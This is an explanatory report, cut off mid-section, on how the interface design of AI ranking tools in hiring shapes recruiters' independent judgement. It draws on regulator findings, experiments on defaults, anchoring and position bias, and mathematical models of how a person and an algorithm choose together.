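# Human control over AI-ranked recommendations: how interface design shapes independent judgement, with evidence from hiring

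## How AI ranking tools work and what human control over them means

AI-ranked recommendations are lists, suggestions or pre-selected choices that software presents to a human decision-maker. For example, a recruiter opens a vacancy and finds the applicants already sorted, or a loan officer sees a suggested answer above the file. Such a tool has a ranking model, which scores and orders the options, and an interface, which covers everything about how the person sees the output. How much the person really decides depends on both the model and the interface, not on the model's accuracy alone.

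Hiring is a useful case because the tools are common there and employers usually keep a human at the end of the process. *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on voluntary talks with more than 30 employers. The ICO concluded that many of them were probably letting the software decide for at least some candidates, although most thought their tools only supported decisions.

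### One vacancy, from request to first contact

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, traces what happens between an employer's request and a message to a candidate. Its example is a fictional vacancy for a senior retrieval engineer, someone who builds search systems.

The software first turns the request into criteria. Experience with search systems in production is a requirement, multilingual work is a preference, and the location is still open. If the software mistakes the preference for a requirement, it excludes people who haven't done multilingual work before anyone has compared them with the other candidates.

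Employers next need a pool of candidates. Some wait for applications, which arrive in an applicant tracking system, the software that stores, filters, ranks and processes them. Others source candidates, meaning they search for people who might fit and may never have applied. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes one tool for this, LinkedIn's Recruiter, which offers both candidate search and recommendations. A database search fetches a limited number of profiles that match on things like job titles and skills, rather than scoring everyone, so a rare job title or a badly scanned CV can keep a qualified person out of the pool.

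The software then filters applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* describe yes/no "kill questions" at the start of an application, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, where a wrong answer ends the application.

The ranking model now scores each remaining candidate for the job and sorts the scores from high to low. The meaning of the score differs between tools. According to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), LinkedIn's score combines estimates of how likely a candidate is to be qualified and how likely they are to respond to the recruiter. The paper bases this description on LinkedIn's own technical publications, some of them several years old. A candidate may therefore rank near the top of such a list partly because they are likely to respond.

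The recruiter usually gets a top-k list, the k candidates with the highest scores, then looks through it, opens some profiles, shortlists a few people and contacts them. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, by Fabris, Rus and colleagues, twelve recruiters thought aloud while doing part of this task. Most read from the top down, and some compared everyone else with the first strong candidate they found. Most also wrongly assumed that the list was sorted by years of experience or number of matching skills, when it was sorted by an overall fitness rating. A recruiter who wants experience and wrongly believes the list is sorted by it has a reason to stop reading early.

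### The choices between the score and the screen

Designers choose how recruiters see the model's scores and how they can respond to them. The table shows two hypothetical tools that run the same ranking model on the same applicants.

| Interface choice | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Highest score first | Broad bands, by application date within each band |
| Cut-off | Nobody below 70 points appears | Everyone who passed the filters appears |
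| Number shown | 10 | 50 per page |
| Score or badge | A number from 0 to 100 | "Strong", "Good", "Partial" or "Limited" |
| Pre-selection | Boxes for the top five already ticked | No box ticked |
| Timing | Scores visible as soon as the list opens | Scores visible after the recruiter has noted a first view |
| Looking further | A click for each profile, a new search for anyone below the cut-off | Full profiles in the list, further pages one click away |
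| Disagreeing | A written reason for every departure | The same single click as agreeing |

A and B would score the same on a test of model accuracy, but a recruiter with an hour to spare would probably produce a rather different shortlist with each.

Hiring products already differ in several of these ways. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, sorts applicants into bands and orders each band by application date, so date rather than merit decides who is listed first among the strong matches. Workday also uses verbal labels, from Strong to Low. greytHR's *How are candidates ranked in the system?* describes a score from 0 to 100 alongside High, Medium and Low categories, and users can sort by the overall score or by a single criterion. Bands avoid false precision between applicants with similar scores, but two similar applicants can still be separated by the border between "Good" and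 "Partial".

Cut-offs have the same problem. The job site Indeed advises employers to choose how many of the highest scorers to interview, for example the top 20 or 30. In the same advice, it warns that a gap of a few points may not mean that one candidate is better. An employer who follows the advice may therefore interview candidate 30 but not candidate 31 because of a meaningless difference in their scores.

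The timing of a score and the effort needed to override it are easier to overlook. Greenhouse requires the hiring team to choose and weight its criteria before any match result appears, so the team commits to a standard before it knows whom that standard favours. However, recruiters then see the score in the table before they open the CV in a side panel. To override a score, a recruiter has to open that panel, click a button under the match summary and work through a further window, whereas they can advance or reject a whole group by selecting the names in the table. The override button changes the label, but a recruiter can also advance a "Limited" candidate without changing it. Employers control some of the interface too. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* asks each employer to decide who may see the results and when staff may override them.

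*Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype on a commercial hiring platform that lets recruiters switch between two ways of ranking candidates, which can change who appears at all. With the switch off, the software orders candidates by a single score. With it on, the software hides random parts of each candidate's data and scores the altered versions, producing a spread of scores for each person. It then draws repeatedly from these spreads to estimate p_ij, the probability that candidate i lands at rank j, and orders the list by each person's expected rank, the sum of j × p_ij over all ranks.

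Both modes used the same scoring function, but their lists had little in common. The researchers measured overlap as the share of people on either list who were on both. It was below a third for 15 of the 16 postings, including 0.136 for a ReactJS developer and zero for a business development manager. The exception was a pharmaceutical warehouse associate, at 0.695. Part of the difference between the lists may come from the masking, since a model should change its score when a key qualification is removed. The comparison does not show which list is better for real vacancies, although expected rank came closer to the true order in artificial data, where that order was known. It does show that a strict order can hide how little separates the candidates. The researchers also put the candidates the model was uncertain about in a separate table, but a focus group participant pointed out that recruiters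 might read the model's uncertainty as a flaw in the candidate.

### Defaults, anchors, position and automation bias

Psychologists and designers have names for the main ways in which such choices can move a decision.

A default is the option that takes effect, or stays selected, if the person does nothing. In Tool A, the top five candidates go to interview unless the recruiter unticks them, but the sixth goes only if the recruiter actively selects them.

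Anchoring is the tendency of a value, order or answer seen first to pull later judgements towards it. A recruiter who sees "62" beside a name before reading the CV may give a rating closer to 62 than a colleague who hasn't seen the score. The effect does not depend on the score being accurate, so it can occur even if the software misread a job title.

Position bias is the extra chance of being seen or chosen that an option gets from its place in a list, with its quality held fixed. Suppose some recruiters see a nurse's CV at rank 2 and others see the same CV at rank 18. If the first group picks her more often, the difference comes from her place in the list.

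Automation bias means accepting a system's output without checking it enough, including when the output is wrong. For example, a tool might label an applicant a strong match for a driving job, and the recruiter might forward the application even though the CV doesn't mention a driving licence.

In a working tool, the candidate at the top of the list usually also has the highest score and perhaps the ticked box, so researchers cannot separate the effects of these cues using a log of who got the interview. They need an experiment that varies one cue at a time.

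### How to test for independent judgement

A person exercises independent judgement when their choice responds to their own reading of the evidence and can depart from the AI's output when the evidence does. They can agree with the AI and still be judging independently. Because independence depends on what the person would have done had the output or the evidence been different, a single decision cannot establish it. A tester has to change the output or the evidence and observe how the person's decisions respond.

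One way to measure how the order of a list affects recruiters' choices is to change the order while keeping the candidates and their profiles the same. The tester randomly assigns recruiters to different orders, then compares how often they choose a given candidate near the top with how often they choose the same candidate near the bottom. The difference is the effect of the order. Fabris and colleagues used a version of this method, showing the same pool either sorted by fitness or with one demographic group moved up. Without reordering, the tester can't learn much from seeing recruiters choose mostly from the top, because careful recruiters would also do so when the list is sorted by fitness.

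The result needs careful interpretation because a recruiter who knows that a good model produced the order has a reason to give it weight, and a switch between two nearly equal candidates does the employer little harm. It is worrying when a clearly better candidate loses their place on the shortlist after moving down the page.

The other way is to plant an error. The tester inserts a recommendation that the candidate's file contradicts, such as a strong match for a nursing post when the candidate has no nursing registration, and sees whether the recruiter rejects it. The same session has to include sound recommendations, because otherwise a recruiter who rejects everything would pass. The file also has to show clearly that the planted recommendation is wrong. As Nair and colleagues point out, nobody knows the "true" outcome of a screening decision, and recruiters often disagree, so planting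 a candidate who is worse only in the tester's opinion would not show whether the recruiter catches errors.

A recruiter can pass one test and fail the other. One recruiter may read every profile regardless of order but still defer to a badge, while another may ignore badges but never scroll past the first screen.

Employers may be tempted to skip the tests and look at how often recruiters accept the tool's suggestions. This number cannot answer the question. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, a the rate at which a recruiter accepts right ones, and b the rate at which the same recruiter accepts wrong ones. Then

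acceptance rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time. A careful recruiter accepts 98% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 90.2%. A colleague who reads nothing and accepts recommendations at random 90% of the time has a rate of 90%. Their logged acceptance rates are almost the same, although the first recruiter catches 80% of the errors and the second catches 10%. If the tool were always right, the correct acceptance rate would be 100%.

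A recruiter is justified in accepting the tool's list when they have grounds to trust it, such as a record of good picks for similar vacancies or a look at the file that turned up nothing against the candidate. Automation bias can lead a recruiter to accept the same list without such grounds. A recruiter who relies on the tool for warehouse jobs because its picks have worked out should check them more carefully when the next vacancy is for a paediatric nurse, but automation bias can lead them to accept the new list just as readily.

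It also matters where the tester plants the error. In a case from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, which the ICO calls rubber-stamping. The manager would probably look closely at an unsuitable candidate planted among the greens, but that would not show that a well-qualified candidate wrongly labelled red would get only a glance.

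### People the list left out

Both tests use only the candidates shown on the screen. A recruiter could pass both and still have no say over candidates who never reached the screen because the database did not contain them, the search missed them, a filter removed them or they scored just below the cut-off. Similarly, Zhao and Wei point out that even a perfect re-ranking step cannot recover a qualified candidate who is absent from the pool.

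Some tools set a fixed limit on how many candidates a recruiter can see. Behzad and colleagues found that Recruiter Lite, LinkedIn's cheaper product, showed 25 candidates per page and only the first 1,000 for any query. It also searched only people within three degrees of connection to the account holder. A narrower query might bring up candidates ranked below the first 1,000, so part of the recruiter's control lies in how they search, but this only helps recruiters who suspect that someone is missing.

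Control over a ranked list includes being able to consider candidates the tool removed or ranked low. The recruiter should be able to see whom each filter removed, search the full pool, and bring a candidate back with about as much effort as it takes to advance one the tool ranked highly. A tester can check this by placing a qualified candidate below the cut-off and seeing whether anyone finds them.

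Recruiters can't read every application. Nair and colleagues assumed 1,000 candidates, with 50 shown to the recruiter. Reading the other 950 applications at a minute each would take nearly 16 hours, but reading a random 20 of them before sending rejections would take 20 minutes. If one in twenty of the 950 were someone the recruiter would have wanted, the sample would include at least one such candidate about 64% of the time.

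## Psychology experiments on defaults, anchors and list order

Psychologists and economists studied defaults, anchors and list order long before employers bought ranking models, and much of what people now expect from AI-ranked lists comes from that work. Many participants were students, online workers or consumers, although some studies tested doctors and estate agents.

### Organ donation and the three explanations for defaults

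The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people become potential donors only if they register (opt-in) with those where people count as donors unless they register an objection (opt-out). Consent rates in the four opt-in countries ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands, where a mass mailing of more than 12 million letters asking people to register had failed to change the rate. Sweden had the lowest rate among the opt-out countries, at 85.9%, and the others were all at 98% or higher.

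In these figures, everyone who hasn't objected counts as consenting, so they don't show how many people had thought about the question. Countries also differ in more than their consent laws. Johnson and Goldstein avoided both problems with an online experiment that asked 161 people whether they would be donors. Anyone who saw a default could change it with a click. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Comparison with this third group shows that the default not to donate roughly halved the share who agreed, while the default to donate hardly changed it.

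Donation rates differed much less than consent rates. After adjusting for things like transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out laws and 14.1 under opt-in laws, an increase of about 16%. Families can object, and hospitals need the capacity to carry out transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the research, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many. A ticked box in a hiring tool is also several steps from the hiring decision, so it may affect who gets an interview more than who gets the job.

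Johnson and Goldstein proposed three reasons why people keep a default. The first is that changing it takes effort. The second is that people may read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is that people treat the default as something they already have, and giving something up feels worse than gaining its equivalent feels good.

A recruiter who finds five candidates already ticked could leave them ticked for three reasons. Unticking one takes time, the ticks look like advice, and removing a candidate may feel like taking away a place that person already has. Only the second reason, implied endorsement, could justify keeping a tick, and only if the tool has a good record.

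### How much defaults change decisions

Jachimowicz, Duncan, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out and opt-in groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In yes/no choices, pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

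Results varied widely around this average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that the default reduced uptake. To look for reasons, the researchers had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design suggested endorsement of the default, made switching difficult, or presented the default as the status quo. Effects were larger in studies rated higher for endorsement or status quo, but not in those rated higher for difficulty of switching.

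Effort may still matter in a hiring tool, because the coders were guessing at what participants experienced and few of the studies varied effort much. Effort can vary far more outside the laboratory, as when Chile at one point replaced a checkbox for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement. The difference in effort between a single click and a written justification for every rejected recommendation is closer to the Chilean case than to most of the experiments.

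### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work on average. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43 in the corrected version of their paper. They also saw signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. This bias inflates the published average, especially when studies are small, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance.

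Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined two kinds of correction, one based on how much less likely unsuccessful results are to be published and the other on whether less precise studies report larger effects. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14.

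The result for "structure" nudges, which include defaults and other changes to how options are arranged, matters more for hiring tools. Their average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data fit an average of zero about as well as an average above zero. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. They did not estimate the effect of defaults separately.

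In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Goldstein, of the organ donation study, was a co-author. They were pessimistic about nudges but made an exception for defaults, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Jachimowicz and colleagues had found no sign that publication bias inflated their average, but they warned that their test can mislead when effects vary as much as these did.

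Replication Index's blog analysis *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the near-zero average also depends on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges should backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. In the models, many unpublished negative results account for the difference. The same data would also fit a lopsided distribution in which most nudges do little, a few do a lot and not many backfire. The published results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

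A complete record of trials avoids this problem. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained all 126 trials run by two large US "nudge units", which test such changes for public bodies. Nudges in these trials raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed much of the gap to publication bias.

Defaults probably change decisions, but 0.68 is a poor forecast of any particular default's effect. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a default experiment run on 11 different groups of participants. It worked in ten, with effects from about 0.2 to 0.9. An employer who wants to know how boxes ticked by default affect its own recruiters would have to run the test on them.

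### Doctors and the number already in the box

Like recruiters, doctors who prescribe painkillers are trained, make similar decisions repeatedly, and use software that may fill in part of the answer. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York, reported in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*. At half of the sites, the software began to suggest 10 tablets for every new opioid prescription. At the others it kept its old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank box. All 490 prescribers could change the number.

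At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, where the software had not changed, from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjusting for differences between the sites, the researchers estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points and reduced prescriptions by an average of 2.1 tablets. Without the comparison sites, they might have attributed the whole 16-point rise to the default.

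The doctors didn't accept the default automatically, since nearly half of the prescriptions at the sites with the new setting were still for more than 10 tablets. Patients there were not significantly more likely to get another opioid prescription within 30 days, so the smaller quantities may have been enough for many of them. If so, the default improved some prescriptions without making the doctors' judgement more independent. A good shortlist could likewise improve some hiring decisions without making recruiters' judgement more independent.

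Professionals may not notice that a default is affecting them. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 surgeons whose software had changed its default from 30 doses to 12. None of them knew about the change, but ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and some of those ten believed they hadn't. Asking recruiters whether a ticked box influences them is therefore not a reliable way to find out, and it would be better to test the effect directly.

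In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) studied a Memphis hospital whose emergency department removed a default of 20 tablets. Senior emergency doctors and senior surgeons then each prescribed about five fewer tablets per prescription, while surgical trainees barely changed. The study had no comparison group, and concern about opioids was growing at the time, so the default may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results don't support the view, held by some of the surgeons, that defaults mostly influence inexperienced colleagues.

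### When experience weakens a default

People who see the results of their choices can learn to reject a default, including a good one. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) reports two online experiments in which participants chose between a recommended default and an alternative 100 times. After each choice, they saw what both options would have paid.

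For one group, the default always paid 0.1 points more than the alternative. For the other, it worked like insurance. It paid 1 point less in 90% of rounds but 10 points more in the remaining 10%. Its average advantage was therefore the same:

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points per round.

The first group accepted the default in 88% of rounds in the first experiment and 89% in the second. The second group accepted it in only 36% and 33%, even though it was the better choice on average. In the second experiment, where the software pre-selected the default, about 90% of participants accepted it at first, but by the third round acceptance in the insurance group had fallen to 38%.

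Roth and colleagues suggest this happens because people rely on a few past cases. If an event happens in 10% of rounds, the chance that five randomly remembered rounds contain none is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so most such samples would make the insurance look like a waste. The researchers expect defaults to backfire like this only where the default gives people a strategy they wouldn't otherwise have. In their experiments, the two options swapped sides at random, so participants could not have told them apart without the label.

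Roth and colleagues did not test the opposite pattern, in which accepting a suggestion usually works but occasionally goes badly wrong. A hiring tool that is right nine times in ten has this pattern. If recruiters also rely on about five remembered cases, most will remember no errors, and practice would make them more likely to accept the tool's suggestions. They would then be least prepared for the rare mistake that a human check is supposed to catch.

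### Anchors and expert judgement

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In front of each participant, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either a low or a high number. The participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. People who had seen the high number gave higher estimates. They could not have been following the number as advice, because it appeared random.

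Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 might move up after reading a strong CV, then stop at the first rating that seems reasonable. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later suggested that the anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. On this account, the recruiter asks whether the candidate is a 62 and notices the parts of the CV that fit a middling candidate. In everyday settings, people may also take a number as a hint, which is sensible if the number is informative.

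These explanations suggest different remedies. Telling recruiters how often the score is wrong should help if they are taking it as a hint, but may do little if the score has already shaped how they read the CV. In that case, asking them to look for reasons the score could be wrong seems more promising. Having recruiters write down their own rating before they see the score avoids the problem under any of the explanations.

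Expertise does not remove the effect of anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a real house and gave them a packet of information about it, varying the listing price. Agents who saw a higher price valued the house more highly, yet few named the listing price as one of their main considerations. Giving it weight was not a mistake, since a listing price normally carries some information, but agents who don't realise how much it influences them cannot correct for a misleading price.

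### Separating position from quality

Search pages and booking sites mix position with quality in the same way as a recruiter's list. On a booking site, let c(A, 1) be the share of visitors who click hotel A when it is first, and c(B, 10) the share who click hotel B when it is tenth. The gap between them has two parts:

c(A, 1) − c(B, 10) = [c(A, 1) − c(A, 10)] + [c(A, 10) − c(B, 10)].

The first bracket is the effect of moving the same hotel down the page. The second is the difference between the hotels when they are in the same place. Suppose 12% of visitors click A at the top and 3% click B in tenth place. An ordinary log shows only the gap of 9 points. If 5% would click A in tenth place, position accounts for 7 of those points and the difference between the hotels for 2, but if 11% would, position accounts for only 1 point.

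Researchers cannot estimate c(A, 10) from the log if the site always puts A first. They can compare hotels with similar prices and star ratings, but the ranking model may also use information the researchers don't have. Randomising the order solves this, because each hotel is then equally likely to appear in any place, whether it is good or bad.

For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues gave students search tasks and tracked their eyes as they read pages of Google results. Some students saw the normal order, while others saw a page with the first two results swapped or the whole list reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the summaries there were less relevant. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong with the altered pages, because they examined them more carefully, but they were still less successful at the tasks.

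Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) used a much larger experiment, in which the travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it to see more, but not whether they booked it after clicking.

If recruiters behave like Expedia's customers, a candidate low on the list loses out because nobody opens the profile, and asking recruiters to judge opened profiles more carefully won't help. Showing fuller profiles in the list or having recruiters open some from further down would make more sense. If position also affects recruiters' opinions of profiles they have read, those changes won't be enough. An employer can tell which is happening by randomising the order and recording which profiles recruiters open and which candidates they shortlist.

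### What carries over to a recruiter's list

The basic effects are likely to carry over to recruiters, since doctors and estate agents showed them despite their training and direct access to the evidence. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Many people have never settled their views on organ donation, but a recruiter is paid to form a view of each candidate and may have filled the same job dozens of times. Jachimowicz and colleagues tentatively suggest that defaults are weaker where people have firmer preferences. A recruiter might therefore resist a pre-ticked choice when hiring another warehouse worker but accept one for a specialist post they barely understand.

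A model's score may contain real information about the candidate, unlike a number from a spun wheel, so how far a recruiter's judgement moves towards it does not measure error. The experiments are more concerning for cases where the score is wrong.

Higher stakes should make recruiters more careful, but not equally careful about every candidate. Hiring someone unsuitable can be embarrassing and expensive, whereas overlooking a good candidate at the bottom of the list usually has no consequences the recruiter will ever see. A recruiter short of time therefore has more reason to check the people the tool recommends than those it ranks low.

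Repeated practice has the same weakness. After every choice, participants in Roth and colleagues' experiments saw what both options would have paid. A recruiter may learn months later how a new employee is doing, but almost never learns how a rejected candidate would have done. Even after years of using the tool, recruiters may know a good deal about its bad recommendations but very little about the good candidates it ranked too low.

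## Mathematical models of choosing from an AI's list

Defaults, anchors and list order all influence people's decisions, but a recruiter who is influenced by a good ranking may decide better because of it. To tell when the influence does harm, someone has to know who the best candidate was, and in real hiring nobody does. In a mathematical model, researchers stipulate who is best and calculate how often that candidate gets picked, though the result holds only for people who behave as the model assumes.

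### An algorithm narrows the list and a person picks

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a choice in two steps. An algorithm ranks n options and shows the top k to a person, who must pick one of those k. The choice counts as a success only if it is the best of all n options. The algorithm makes the decision when k = 1, and the person makes it alone when k = n.

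Complementarity here means that a person and an algorithm together pick the best option more often than either would alone.

Neither of them sees the true order clearly. The Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, measures how wrong an ordering is by counting the pairs of options that it has the wrong way round. Take three candidates, A, B and C, from best to worst. The order B, A, C has one such error, and C, B, A has three. An ordering π with d(π) errors has the probability

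P(π) = e^(−φ × d(π)) / Z,

where φ is the accuracy and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra error divides the probability by e^φ, which is about 2.7 when φ = 1. The higher φ is, the more often the ordering comes out right or nearly right.

An unanchored person forms an ordering independently of the algorithm's. For an anchored person, Donahue and colleagues replace d(π) with a weighted average:

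(1 − w) × (errors against the true order) + w × (disagreements with the algorithm's order).

The anchoring weight w runs from 0, where the person judges independently of the algorithm, to 1, where they treat the algorithm's order as if it were the truth and their own view of the candidates has no effect.

### Why two independent lists beat one

Under Theorem 1, a person and an algorithm together pick the best option more often than either would alone if they are equally accurate, the person is unanchored, and the algorithm shows the person exactly two options from a set of three or more.

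The proof compares gains with losses. In a gain, the algorithm ranks the wrong option first and the best one second, but the person chooses the best one. In a loss, the algorithm ranks the best option first, but the person chooses the other. Swapping the best option with its rival in both the algorithm's and the person's orderings pairs each gain with exactly one loss. There are therefore equally many of each, and the result depends on which are more likely.

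The swap removes one error from the algorithm's ordering, because the two options were next to each other at the top, and this makes the loss more likely. But it also adds at least one error to the person's ordering, which had the best option above its rival and now has it below. If the algorithm and the person are equally accurate, the second effect at least cancels the first, so each gain is at least as likely as its matching loss.

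Some gains are much more likely than the corresponding losses. Suppose the algorithm's order is C, A, B and the person's is A, B, C. The swap produces A, C, B and C, B, A, which raises the total number of errors from two to four. At φ = 1, the gain is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the loss.

Under full anchoring, the team always does worse than the algorithm alone (Theorem 2). This holds for any list that includes at least two options but not all of them, however accurate the person and the algorithm are. The proof uses the same swap, which still makes the algorithm's ordering more accurate and the loss more likely. The person's ordering no longer offsets this, because a fully anchored person measures errors against the algorithm's order. Exchanging two names in both orderings therefore only relabels them, and the person's ordering is exactly as likely as before.

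### Three candidates, two on the screen

The calculation below shows how large these effects can be in the smallest case, applying the model's formulas to n = 3, k = 2 and φ = 1 for both person and algorithm. Its percentages do not come from the paper.

The six possible orderings have 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 errors, so

Z = 1 + 2e⁻¹ + 2e⁻² + e⁻³ ≈ 2.056.

Dividing each term by Z gives the second column of the table. The last two columns give the chance that the person then picks A.

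| Algorithm's order | Probability | Shown | A picked, no anchoring | A picked, full anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% | A and B | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% | A and C | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| B, A, C | 17.9% | B and A | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% | C and A | 84.4% | 26.9% |
| B, C, A | 6.6% | B and C | 0% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% | C and B | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm puts A first in the top two rows, so it is right 48.6% + 17.9% = 66.5% of the time. The person alone has the same accuracy.

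An unanchored person places A above B in three of the six orderings (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B), with a combined probability of 73.1%. The same sum for A above C gives 84.4%. The algorithm shows A with B 66.5% of the time and A with C 24.5% of the time, so together they succeed with probability

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 ≈ 0.693.

A fully anchored person keeps the algorithm's first choice 73.1% of the time and switches to its second choice 26.9% of the time, whoever those candidates are. A is first 66.5% of the time and second 24.5% of the time, so the result is

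0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 ≈ 0.552.

Both people overrule the algorithm fairly often. The unanchored person's departures recover 18.6 percentage points and lose 15.9, because they draw on what that person knows about the candidates. The anchored person's departures recover 6.6 points and lose 17.9, because they are slips in copying the list. These slips carry no information about the candidates, and the list's first choice is right far more often than its second.

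Always accepting the top candidate gives 66.5% accuracy. Independence in this example is therefore worth as much as raising a blindly accepted algorithm's accuracy to 69.3%, which would take an increase in φ from 1 to about 1.10. Improving the algorithm is a very inefficient way to offset full anchoring, because the algorithm alone would have to be right about 92% of the time to bring the anchored team up to 69.3%.

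The 55.2% figure describes an anchored person, who in the model takes the AI's list as the truth and then reproduces it badly. This is different from rubber-stamping, since a recruiter who forwards the top name every time gets 66.5%. For the anchored person, φ measures how accurately they copy the list instead of how well they judge candidates. With φ = 3 for the person, the result rises to 64.5%. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss, but the loss is small when the person copies accurately.

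### Partial anchoring

Most recruiters presumably fall between the two extremes. In the three-candidate example, an anchoring weight of 0.2 lowers the success rate from 69.3% to 66.8%, a weight of 0.25 lowers it to 66.1%, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 62.4%. The advantage over accepting the top name disappears at a weight of only about 0.22, partly because it was under three points to begin with.

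Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring with five options. The team did better than either the person or the algorithm alone when the anchoring weight was fairly small, the list was short, or both. They found a similar pattern with a different kind of noise, in which the person and the algorithm each estimate a value for every option and rank the options by those estimates, so the result is not specific to the Mallows formula.

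They conclude that it may be best to show an anchored person fewer options, possibly only one. That follows if the aim is to find the best option as often as possible. But showing only one would make little sense for an employer who wants a human to decide, because it leaves nothing to choose. Reducing the anchoring would serve both aims.

### When one of them is more accurate

A person and an algorithm can do better together than either would alone, even if one is slightly less accurate than the other. For three options with two shown, Donahue and colleagues prove that this accuracy gap can be much larger when the person is the more accurate of the two. In the example, if an unanchored person alone is right 66.5% of the time, the team beats both as long as the algorithm alone is right between about 58.7% and 70.4% of the time. Below that range, the person would do better alone, and above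 it, the algorithm would.

Whichever is more accurate, the person or the algorithm, should choose last. Suppose one has φ = 1.3, and so is right 74.2% of the time alone, while the other has φ = 1. The team is right 74.3% of the time if the person is the more accurate one, but only 71.4% if the algorithm is. A more accurate algorithm helps mostly by getting A onto the list, which already happens about nine times in ten, so there is more to gain from a person who makes the final choice more accurately.

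The 71.4% is also less than the algorithm would achieve alone, because an unanchored person, though fully independent, ignores the order of the list even when the algorithm is more accurate. Someone who knew both accuracies and both orderings could reach 75.0% by accepting the algorithm's first choice unless their own ordering put that candidate last and the algorithm's second choice first. This person would usually agree with the algorithm but would still exercise independent judgement. When the person and the algorithm are equally accurate, using the order in this way adds nothing, because 69.3% is already the most that anyone could get from the two orderings.

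Independence also requires different sources of error. Donahue and colleagues point out that a person and an algorithm may make the same mistakes even without anchoring, because they rely on similar information. If a recruiter and a ranking model both overrate a famous former employer, they will tend to agree on the wrong candidate, even if the recruiter never sees the model's ranking.

*Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, by Shahkar, Song and colleagues, extends the analysis to people and algorithms whose typical ranking is itself wrong. In its opening example, the first agent picks the best of three options 90% of the time and the third-best otherwise. The second agent picks the best 80% of the time and the second-best otherwise. If the first agent shortlists its top two, the shortlist always contains the best and third-best options. The second agent always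 picks the best over the third-best, so together they are right every time.

More generally, they find that disagreement between the person and the AI about the wrong options always helps, while disagreement about which option is best usually hurts. An employer would therefore want a tool that overrates different unsuitable candidates from the ones its recruiters overrate. A tool trained to imitate the recruiters' past choices is unlikely to do this.

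### A recommendation that is costly to overrule

Anchoring changes what the person believes about the candidates. A recommendation can also change a decision without changing those beliefs, if the person expects trouble for ignoring it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this second effect by treating the recommendation as a default.

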